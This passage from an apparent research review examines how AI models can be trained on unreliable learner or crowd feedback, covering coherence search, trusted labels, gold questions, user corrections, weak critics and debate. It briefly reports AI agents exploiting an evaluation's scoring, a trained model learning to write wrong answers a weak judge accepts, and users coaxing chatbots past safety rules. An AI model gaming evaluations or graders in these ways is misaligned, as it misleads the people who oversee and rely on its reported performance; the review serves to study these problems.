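| Left to right | false | true | false | true | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| Mixed | true | false | false | true | 0.30 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All true | true | true | true | true | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

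The formula counts each contradiction twice, once from each side, so the last row has an I(D) of 4. Without that penalty, labelling everything true would tie for the highest score. The left-to-right labelling contains no contradictions and scores lower only because it is less natural to the model.

Trying every combination would take too long with thousands of examples, so the method builds up the labels step by step:

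1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, favouring those with a logical link to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in view of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and keep the one with the best score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

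Step 5 lets the search escape from a poor start, and step 2 can return to earlier examples and relabel them. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. After the search, they fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. These are the resulting accuracies, in percent, for Llama 3 models trained on labels from different sources:

| Task | Benchmark's correct labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o's labels | Coherence search |
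|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true? | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The second row is the best evidence that this approach can overcome shared error, because the questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The labels the model found most coherent mostly matched the truth rather than the popular mistake. However, the test had been public for years, and Wen and colleagues could not check whether its answers were in Llama's pretraining data. In the third row, the method beat training on labels from one crowdworker per item, but the majority vote of four people determined the correct answers in the test, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

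Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and these labels replaced human comparisons in RLHF. A second assistant was trained the same way on high-quality human labels. A separate Anthropic reward model scored the two about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were particularly good.

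To show where the method must fail, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had to judge which of two poems was better when only one mentioned the sun. The coherence search did no better than guessing, because nothing in pretraining could reveal this preference. A lecturer's marking conventions pose the same problem, so even an unreliable student's labels contain information that the model lacks. This may also help explain the poor results in reward modelling, since people's preferences between replies depend partly on taste and on the instructions they received.

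### When something stands out more than truth

A search like this may easily find correctness in a tidy benchmark, where little else separates the examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They replaced the coherence search with a related method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. It labels examples by prompting the model with its own previous answers over several rounds. They also tested probes, which look for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. Some of the probes learned from correct labels on an easier task.

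In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers picked one at random and added a character who agreed with it. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution instead usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think agreement did the most damage because it is the most noticeable of these features to the model.

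Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had a label for accuracy and a label for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method sorted the statements mainly by leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, all of them still did so, except some combinations of many probes.

The methods were also overconfident. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were nearly as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Combining several probes or adding correct labels from an easier task helped in some tests, but no technique was reliable in all of them.

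When a student writes "I think it's 50", the text that the model reads includes an endorsement of an answer, the feature that caused the most harm in the mathematics test. A method that looks for the most noticeable pattern could sort answers by whether the student agreed with them. The model would then absorb the student's mistakes even if the developer had discarded every rating.

### Automated research on weak supervision

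In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much higher performance gap recovered (PGR) than earlier work had achieved on chat data. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods, using a weak supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong model with 4 billion, and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days, or 800 cumulative hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

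The result may depend heavily on the test. In a technical post on the same work, Anthropic says the agents exploited the scoring in unanticipated ways, and that future evaluations should let agents improve without overfitting. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

According to The Decoder, the agents had access to an evaluation server while they worked. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, so the agents could use those labels indirectly to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. A developer who has only learners' feedback cannot check methods this way. A proof in the next section shows that unlabelled data cannot reveal which supervisor to trust.

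## The view that some trusted labels are indispensable

The methods described so far rely on the answers that learners or models give. People who favour trusted labels argue that no such method can detect a mistake that everyone makes, however much feedback the developer collects. A small number of trusted labels may be enough, because developers need them only to settle what they can't determine from the other data.

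### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose three students mark two essays, and there are two possibilities for the true marks:

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Truth, version A | Truth, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long essay | 72 | 75 | 78 | 75 | 65 |
| Short essay | 67 | 70 | 73 | 70 | 80 |

In version A, the students' average mark is exactly right for both essays. In version B, the students on average overrate the long essay by 10 points and underrate the short one by 10, and all three prefer the worse essay. The students' marks, and therefore their disagreements, are the same in both versions.

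This works for any set of marks. Each mark is the truth plus an error, and for any number h,

truth + error = (truth + h) + (error − h).

If h is the same for every student, subtracting one student's mark from another's for the same essay cancels it, even if h differs from essay to essay. If h were also the same for every essay, all the true marks would shift equally and preference comparisons would be unaffected. The harmful shifts vary between answers, as a preference for length does.

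An algorithm can still choose version A by assuming that students' errors average out to zero, as Piech and colleagues' grading model does. But the choice then depends entirely on that assumption, not on the marks. Likewise, an algorithm can decide whether Ana and Ben, the invented learners in the Dawid-Skene example, were right about proof 6 only by making an assumption.

A single trusted mark of 65 for the long essay would rule out version A.

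### Choosing between supervisors

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, apply this argument to a developer who trains a model on a weighted mixture of labels from several weak supervisors, such as different groups of learners. The most accurate group should not always get the most weight. A model filters out errors that it cannot represent, so a less accurate group can be the better one to learn from.

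Suppose one group of students misjudges essays by 3 points because of their length and makes no other errors. A second group has a length bias of only 1 point, but also makes 6-point errors in a pattern the model cannot represent. The second group's typical error is about 6.1 points, twice the first group's. A model that can represent length would still be more accurate if trained on the second group's scores, with an error of 1 point instead of 3.

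To choose well, the developer has to know which errors the model will copy, and Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot show this. In their example, each answer has three features, and each feature is worth +1 or −1. Call them length, tone and layout. The model can represent length and tone but not layout. Two supervisors give these scores:

first supervisor = 2 × length + tone + layout

second supervisor = −2 × length + tone − layout

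The true quality is either ½ × length + layout or its negative, −½ × length − layout. Both are consistent with everything the developer can observe, including any model trained on the supervisors' scores.

If the first supervisor gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the model learns to predict (4w − 2) × length + tone. The best multiplier for length is ½ in the first case, which requires w = 5/8, and −½ in the second, which requires w = 3/8. Choosing the wrong one of these weights adds 1 to the model's average squared error. Equal weights add 0.25 in both cases, and no method without trusted labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

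With m supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most m − 1 missing numbers, however large the model is. The expected extra error from imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of trusted labels, and Li and Cai prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. They also simulated deciding whether a model trained on each supervisor's labels would outperform that supervisor. With 256 supervisors, getting every answer right nine times in ten took about 100 trusted labels when the supervisors were in effect copies of one another, and 749 when they were unrelated.

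Combining weak labels with trusted ones beats any method that uses trusted labels alone when trusted labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and the best mixture of supervisors captures most of the truth.

These results cover only squared error and linear models, such as a new final layer on a network whose other layers stay fixed, and all the experiments used synthetic data. The basic impossibility is much more general, because moving h from the error to the truth leaves the feedback unchanged whatever model the developer trains. Random checks can also miss rare topics. If a topic makes up 1% of the items, 100 randomly chosen trusted labels will miss it about 37% of the time.

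### When most of the data is unreliable

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked what a developer can recover when only a fraction α of the data is good and the rest could be anything. The task looks hopeless if α is one half, because half of a class might multiply before adding while the other half works from left to right, and each group's answers would be internally consistent.

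Their solution, which they call list-decodable learning, is to return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Bad data that resembles the good data can bias the result only slightly, while bad data that looks very different forms its own cluster. If a quarter of the data is good, there is room for only about four separate clusters of that size, so the list can stay short. The list gets less accurate as good data becomes scarcer. When the task is to estimate an average, the error of the best answer grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, where α is the fraction of the data that is good.

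Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant use the term "semi-verified model" for the case where the developer also has a few trusted examples and uses them to choose from the list. Choosing among m candidates takes roughly log(m) examples. If each example eliminates half of the remaining candidates, four are enough to choose among 16. An example helps only if the candidates disagree about it. The correct answer to 6 + 4 × 5 is 26, which rules out working from left to right because that gives 50. The answer to 4 × 5 + 6 doesn't rule it out, because working from left to right also gives the correct answer, 26.

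The guarantee holds even against deliberate deception, so it also covers honest mistakes. But a sizeable part of the data must come from people who get the material right; if nobody in the class has the right idea, the list will not include it.

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), the same three researchers worked out a version for crowd rating and peer grading, in which a manager rates a few items personally. The method has three steps:

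1. Estimate which items each rater would put at the top, using the fact that reliable raters roughly agree on the ranking.
2. Compare these estimated rankings with the manager's own ratings.
3. Average the rankings that match best, and use the result to select the top items.

The manager's workload does not grow with the number of raters. The proof allows for random errors in the manager's ratings and for reliable raters who differ in how strict they are. However, it requires many ratings. Suppose half the raters are reliable and the developer wants to select the best 10% of items, with an average quality within 0.1 of the true best 10% on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give 1,000 ratings from the manager and 800,000 from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the requirement for each rater is probably higher than necessary.

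In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) study yes-or-no questions that most people may get wrong. They cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose that 30% of annotators are reliable and get any given item wrong at most 1% of the time. Then at least about 29.7% of the answers to each question are correct, and at most 70.3% can be wrong. If 80% of annotators agree, they must be right. If only 60% agree, the developer asks an expert and can drop the annotators who got the question wrong. The number of questions for the expert does not grow with the size of the dataset.

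A real class may not contain such a group. If 30% of annotators are reliable, the proof requires their error rate to be below 1.9% on every question, but most learners are reliable on only some topics.

Later work has made the lists more accurate. Earlier methods could not distinguish the average of all the good data from the average of an unusual part of it, so even their best candidate could be far from the truth. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that a longer list can bring the best candidate as close to the truth as the developer wants. The proof covers data with a bell-shaped distribution and a known spread. The number of trusted examples needed to choose from the list does not depend on how many quantities the developer is estimating at once. But by the paper's formulas, halving the permitted error requires about 16 times as many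 trusted examples and raises the length of the list to roughly its fourth power.

### Separating goals from mistakes

A similar problem arises when a developer tries to work out what people want. Suppose a student prefers a short, wrong explanation to a long, correct one. The student may want a correct explanation but have misjudged which one is correct, or may just want a short one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and includes the person's biases. They prove that if the planner can be anything, any goal fits any behaviour. For example, a person who pursues a goal perfectly acts just like someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst way to achieve it. Observing the person in more situations does not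 show which goal they have.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response to such ambiguity, also fails, because some absurd explanations are extremely simple. One is that the person has no goal and follows a fixed list of actions. Another is that the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do. A realistic account of human goals and biases would be longer than either. They conclude that developers need "normative assumptions", such as that people usually act sensibly, which observation alone cannot supply.

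One objection is that this shows only that a realistic account is complicated. That account may still be the shortest way to reproduce the behaviour, since a program that imitates a person well might have to represent the person's goals and biases. The argument might also be too broad, because it seems to apply equally to physics, where a "law" could list everything that ever happened. But neither point rules out the explanation with the opposite goal, which is about as simple as the realistic one. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no future data can change their relative probability.

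A more practical reply is that modest assumptions may be enough. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated agents that moved around a grid with rewards in some squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. The researchers inferred each agent's goals from its behaviour, then measured how much of the maximum reward a planner could earn by pursuing the inferred goals:

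| Assumption | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Agents plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Agents plan well, with random errors | 79.7% |
| Biases unknown, but goals known on some tasks | 89.5% |
| Biases unknown, but planning close to perfect | 86.4% |
| Biases unknown, with neither of these aids | 2.6% |

The known goals in the third row are a kind of trusted label, but they covered 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, far more than a few. Simulated agents with simple, regular biases are also much easier to interpret than people. Shah and colleagues found that the neural network they used as a planner introduced errors that outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

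Mistakes can even help once the developer knows what form they take. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't show their preference. An over-optimistic person reveals it by taking the risk and heading for the reward they prefer.

Preference comparisons are also less informative when people see only part of what a model did, a case that *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses for RLHF. Different scoring rules can then predict exactly the same choices, so even unlimited comparisons would not show which rule is right. A student is in this position when they can read an AI tutor's explanation but cannot see whether it tested its advice.

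### Hidden questions with known answers

Crowdsourcing companies have long used trusted labels in the form of gold questions, which have known answers and are mixed in with ordinary ones. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes their main use, estimating how well each worker performs. Workers can also learn from gold questions if they see the right answer afterwards.

Each gold question takes the place of one whose answer the developer needs, so Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied how many are enough. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives the resulting rule of thumb: when a developer judges workers only by gold questions, each worker should get the square root of the number of labels they provide. Someone who labels 100 items would get 10 gold questions, which is enough for only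 a rough estimate of their accuracy. For a worker who is right 70% of the time, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. The students at Berkeley gave four or five ratings each, so they would have had about two gold questions each.

According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), a developer needs between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, which should have answers known with certainty and otherwise resemble the rest of the data. These two criteria can conflict, because the questions with the most certain answers are often the easiest, while learners are most likely to share a misconception on harder ones. A student could therefore pass every gold question and still share the class's misconceptions on the harder questions.

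Common ways of maintaining gold questions can make this worse. For *SemStyle* (2018), a study of image captions, workers had to get at least 70% of the gold questions right. The researchers revised or removed gold questions that workers consistently missed, and added new ones on which all three annotators agreed. This is sensible if the original answers were mistaken or unclear, but with learners it could remove the questions that expose a shared error and turn the class's misconceptions into official answers.

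Gold questions also lose their value when workers recognise them, and classmates can easily help each other spot them. Both crowdsourcing papers mention the alternative of having experts check selected answers after workers have given them.

Rewarding students for agreeing with each other cannot replace such checks. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) points out that students can judge an essay's length, formatting and grammar at a glance. If they all grade on those features, they will agree without having assessed the argument.

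### Where to spend an expert's time

Items on which candidate models or groups of learners disagree are the most useful to check when choosing between them. But these items will never reveal an error that all the models or groups share, so the developer should also check some items on which everyone agrees. If 5% of the unanimous answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

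Experts can also correct the reward model during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks without answer keys. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI safety experiments. In both cases, a copy of the model being trained served as the reward model, and a stronger Claude model took the place of a human expert.

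Training ran in rounds. The model learned from the grader's scores for a while, then the expert wrote comments on some of its latest answers, and the researchers used these to improve the grader before continuing. They compared the results with training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. The percentages below are the share of that improvement each method achieved:

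| How the grader learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all; the expert only showed when to stop training | 8% | 39% |
| Written marking guidelines in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a smaller set of expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
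| Fine-tuning on a larger set | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The expert's comments mattered more than the scores. A grader trained only on the expert's scores soon became unreliable, and the stories began to get worse within 200 training steps of each update. Graders trained on the comments alone did as well as those trained on both.

Ye and Benton also tried choosing which answers the expert should review when writing the grader's prompt. They picked either the answers the grader scored least consistently or those where its scores differed most from the expert's. Neither method worked better than picking answers at random.

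Even the methods that needed the fewest expert judgements used thousands, which would be a lot of work for a lecturer. The study covered two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. A language model also gives more consistent feedback than a group of human experts probably would, so the methods could save less expert work in practice.

### When experts are wrong or unavailable

One objection is that trusted labels may not deserve trust. In Snow and colleagues' experiment, the expert mislabelled the president of Egypt as the head of a company. Sometimes there is no answer key. One researcher quoted in *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) said that without one, quality control was "almost near to impossible to achieve."

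The proofs by Li and Cai and by Steinhardt and colleagues both allow trusted labels to contain random errors, as long as the labels are right on average. An expert's consistent bias is a bigger problem, because it creates another hidden shift. If lecturers overrate long essays as students do, their marks will confirm the students' mistake, and consulting more lecturers with the same bias will not help.

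Supporters reply that the best trusted labels do not depend on anyone's opinion. A program passes its tests or fails them, a computer can check each step of a formal proof, and 6 + 4 × 5 is 26 whatever the class thinks. Developers already train models on such checks in mathematics and programming, and can produce them in large numbers. For the Berkeley tutor, a developer could record whether the student's next submission passed the test that the previous one failed. That would be better evidence that the tutor helped than a click on "helpful", although a student can fix a bug by luck or despite a poor explanation.

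Essays, design work and explanations rarely have a test like this. Steinhardt and colleagues note that known answers make little sense for open-ended tasks, where several responses can be equally good, and suggest having someone judge a few results afterwards. On such tasks, a developer can measure learners' errors only against a standard that somebody has chosen.

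## The view that learners should be asked different questions and given help

A beginner who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct can usually say which sentence confused them. They also know what they were trying to do and whether the reply did what they asked. Supporters of better-designed feedback want developers to collect this information instead of asking learners to judge answers and then correcting their judgments. A class can share a misconception about the order of operations, but it cannot share one about where each student got stuck. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about preferences, on which it describes people as "definitionally more accurate" than any AI.

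The Berkeley tutor, for example, could ask "Which line of this explanation couldn't you follow?" instead of "Was this helpful?" A developer could give the student's answer to the model, have it rewrite the explanation, and train on the rewrite. The student wouldn't have to judge whether the explanation was true. This wouldn't catch every error, though, because a student who finds a wrong explanation clear won't report any confusion.

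When a developer does need learners to judge an answer, supporters recommend helping them do it. Yoo and colleagues, for example, provided dictionaries to people labelling text in a language they were studying. An AI can now help by criticising an answer, gathering evidence or arguing one side of a question.

### The dispute over corrections in conversation

Chatbot users say what they wanted without being asked. They rephrase a request, point out a mistake, explain how to fix it or ask for something that was missing. Researchers disagree about whether training on these messages helps.

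In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who used a free GPT service for everyday tasks, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

The rare praise was a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of them were trying to get around the chatbot's safety rules and used praise to encourage it.

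Liu, Zhang and Choi therefore concentrated on complaints. For each test they took 20,000 conversations and had GPT-4o-mini write a new reply to the original request. In one version it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the first reply and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned two models, each with 7 billion parameters, on the new replies. GPT-4 graded the results on 80 short questions and on 500 longer, harder ones. These are the scores with WildChat data:

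| Training data | Short questions: Vicuna | Short questions: Mistral | Harder questions: Vicuna | Harder questions: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, with praise and complaints as votes | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies in both of the last two rows, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the complaint. Showing it the complaint improved scores on the short questions but lowered them on the harder ones. With LMSYS data, the complaints again lowered both models' scores on harder questions, and only Vicuna improved on the short ones.

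Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that the harder questions already state clearly what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. Faulty detection may also have contributed. They used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints, and in a test on the hand-labelled conversations it found only 36% of the feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% were feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback was useful and that automatic graders failed to notice. They took replies to 500 difficult requests and had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors of four kinds, such as reversing cause and effect or naming the wrong software library. The same model and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve the replies, with or without a comment from a simulated user. These are the percentages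 of errors that they fixed:

| User's comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Says only that something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Says what is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Even the vaguest comment helped, which suggests that learners who sense a problem but cannot solve it could still give useful feedback. But every simulated comment was true, and real learners will sometimes object to a correct answer.

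The researchers also used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% with Gemini and from 26% to 53% with Qwen. They first removed feedback that applied only to the person who gave it, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. An AI filter classified 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. Liu, Zhang and Choi did not describe a filter like this, so about half of the complaints they used may have taught the models one person's wishes.

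Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the reply written with the user's feedback had fixed the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared that reply with the one written without feedback, and could declare a tie. On the real conversations, it chose the fixed reply only 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% of the time when Qwen had. Further tests suggested that models are worse at judging problems they could not have fixed alone, and that changes in style affect their judgments too much.

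The same blind spot could have affected GPT-4's grades in the earlier study, especially on the harder questions. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown that better grading would reverse that study's results. Their measure of success on real conversations is also weak. An AI judge decided whether each new reply had addressed the user's feedback, which favours a model that has read the feedback. Human annotators agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If a student insists that 6 + 4 × 5 is 50 and the model gives in, the judge could count the new reply as a success.

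*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) provides evidence that training on follow-up messages can work. The method compares the probabilities a model gives to each token before and after it reads the user's next message. Training moves the model towards the second set of probabilities, so that it behaves more as if it had known the user's reaction in advance. Training on WildChat conversations improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities.

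It remains unclear how often learners' corrections are wrong and how many of those errors a model would absorb. Neither side of the dispute separated users who were right from users who were mistaken. In a subject with an answer key, a developer could check which corrections are valid, then compare a model trained on all of them with one trained on only the valid ones.

### Weak critics

A learner's comment is less dangerous if the model treats it as a suggestion rather than a verdict. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, with a small model in the learner's place. A stronger model answers a question, the small model comments on the answer, and the stronger model revises it. The small model does not have to solve the problem or choose the best answer. It might only comment that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking.

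On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model alone was right 40% of the time, but its comments raised the strong model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75%, or two more problems. With another pair of models, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52% on difficult science questions. The researchers did not report how well the strong models did when they revised their answers without comments, so some of these gains may come from having a second attempt.

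Bad comments did not help the strong model. Given 16 attempts at each science question and no comments, it answered 83.8% of the questions correctly at least once. This rose to 92.4% when it was given a comment that had previously turned a wrong answer into a right one, where such a comment existed. With a comment that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the figure was 83.3%.

Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer as they would after reading a good comment. Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. For training, they kept only comments that led to a correct answer and passed a check for relevance. The method reduces what the weak critic has to know, but it still needs trusted labels or another way to recognise a correct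 revision.

### Students who revised AI-written hints

In *Bridging Learnersourcing and AI*, Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2023) had students check an AI's work. In two weekly exercises, 72 master's students on a data visualization course saw a flawed program beside a correct one and wrote a hint for the flawed program's author. Each week, some students wrote the hint unaided, while others revised one from GPT-4 after being warned that it might be wrong or incomplete. The groups swapped roles in the second week.

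| | Week 1: unaided | Week 1: revised | Week 1: GPT-4 | Week 2: unaided | Week 2: revised | Week 2: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that covered every mistake | 48% | 66% | Yes | 19% | 25% | No |
| Average usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 6 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |

Students who started from GPT-4's hint did somewhat better than those who wrote their own, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the first week, GPT-4's hint covered every mistake, but a third of the students' revisions left at least one out. A developer who assumed that every revision was an improvement would have trained the model to prefer those worse hints. In the second week, when GPT-4's hint had missed something, only a quarter of the revisions covered everything.

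Most revised hints were about as useful as the ones students started from. One student complained that GPT-4 "pigeonholes me into a thought process". Singh and colleagues suggest having students write their own hint first and then showing them the AI's as a second opinion. That order would also give a developer an independent judgement to compare with the revised one.

### Critiques and evidence

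AI-written critiques can point out flaws that a non-expert would miss. An early example is CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that looks for errors in code. It outperformed individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues, people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help make people more accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's replies, it was right 87.7% of the time, while recruited raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

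The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. Search results and quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the fact-checker's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

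Combining the fact-checker's confident verdicts with the majority votes of people who had seen the evidence was 91.3% accurate overall, better than the fact-checker alone. In a later round, after practice had raised the raters' unaided accuracy to 82.7%, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Help designed for beginners may therefore need to change as they learn.

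### Debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

Early results were mixed. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A student marking a proof is closer to the second case, because they can read every line but may not understand it.

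Two later studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60%.

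*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, so the study is a good test of whether debate can overcome shared error. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. When the researchers combined the judgements by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

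An accuracy of 57.6% is still low for training data. A developer would need about 43 times as many labels as with error-free ones, according to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' formula for noisy comparisons, even if the remaining mistakes were random. Carro and colleagues found that selecting judgements made with high confidence gave better labels. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the question, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were right, compared with 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

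Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that just missed statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation from tests on code and logic. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore start by showing learners a single critique and asking them to check one specific claim in it.

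In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to act as a critic of solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. Without the critic, the judge became less reliable as training continued, because the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

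This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials, the critic learned to write long critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves less room for a clear explanation.

### Help that persuades without informing

Models can learn to persuade their evaluators during training, but a helper can mislead people without any such training. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges kept a correct answer only 49.3% of the time when a single adviser argued against it. They could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, since 74.7% changed their minds when the adviser correctly argued against a wrong answer.

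This is a particular problem for pooling. Suppose that, without help, 60% of a large class would judge each claim correctly, so that the majority is nearly always right. Everyone then reads advice from the same source, which is right on half of the claims. At the rates in Rahman and colleagues' study, about 84% of the class would be right when the advice is right, but only 37% when it is wrong. The average student would still be right about 60% of the time, but the majority would be right on only half of the claims, because the advice leads students to make the same errors. Collecting some answers before students see any help would keep those answers independent.

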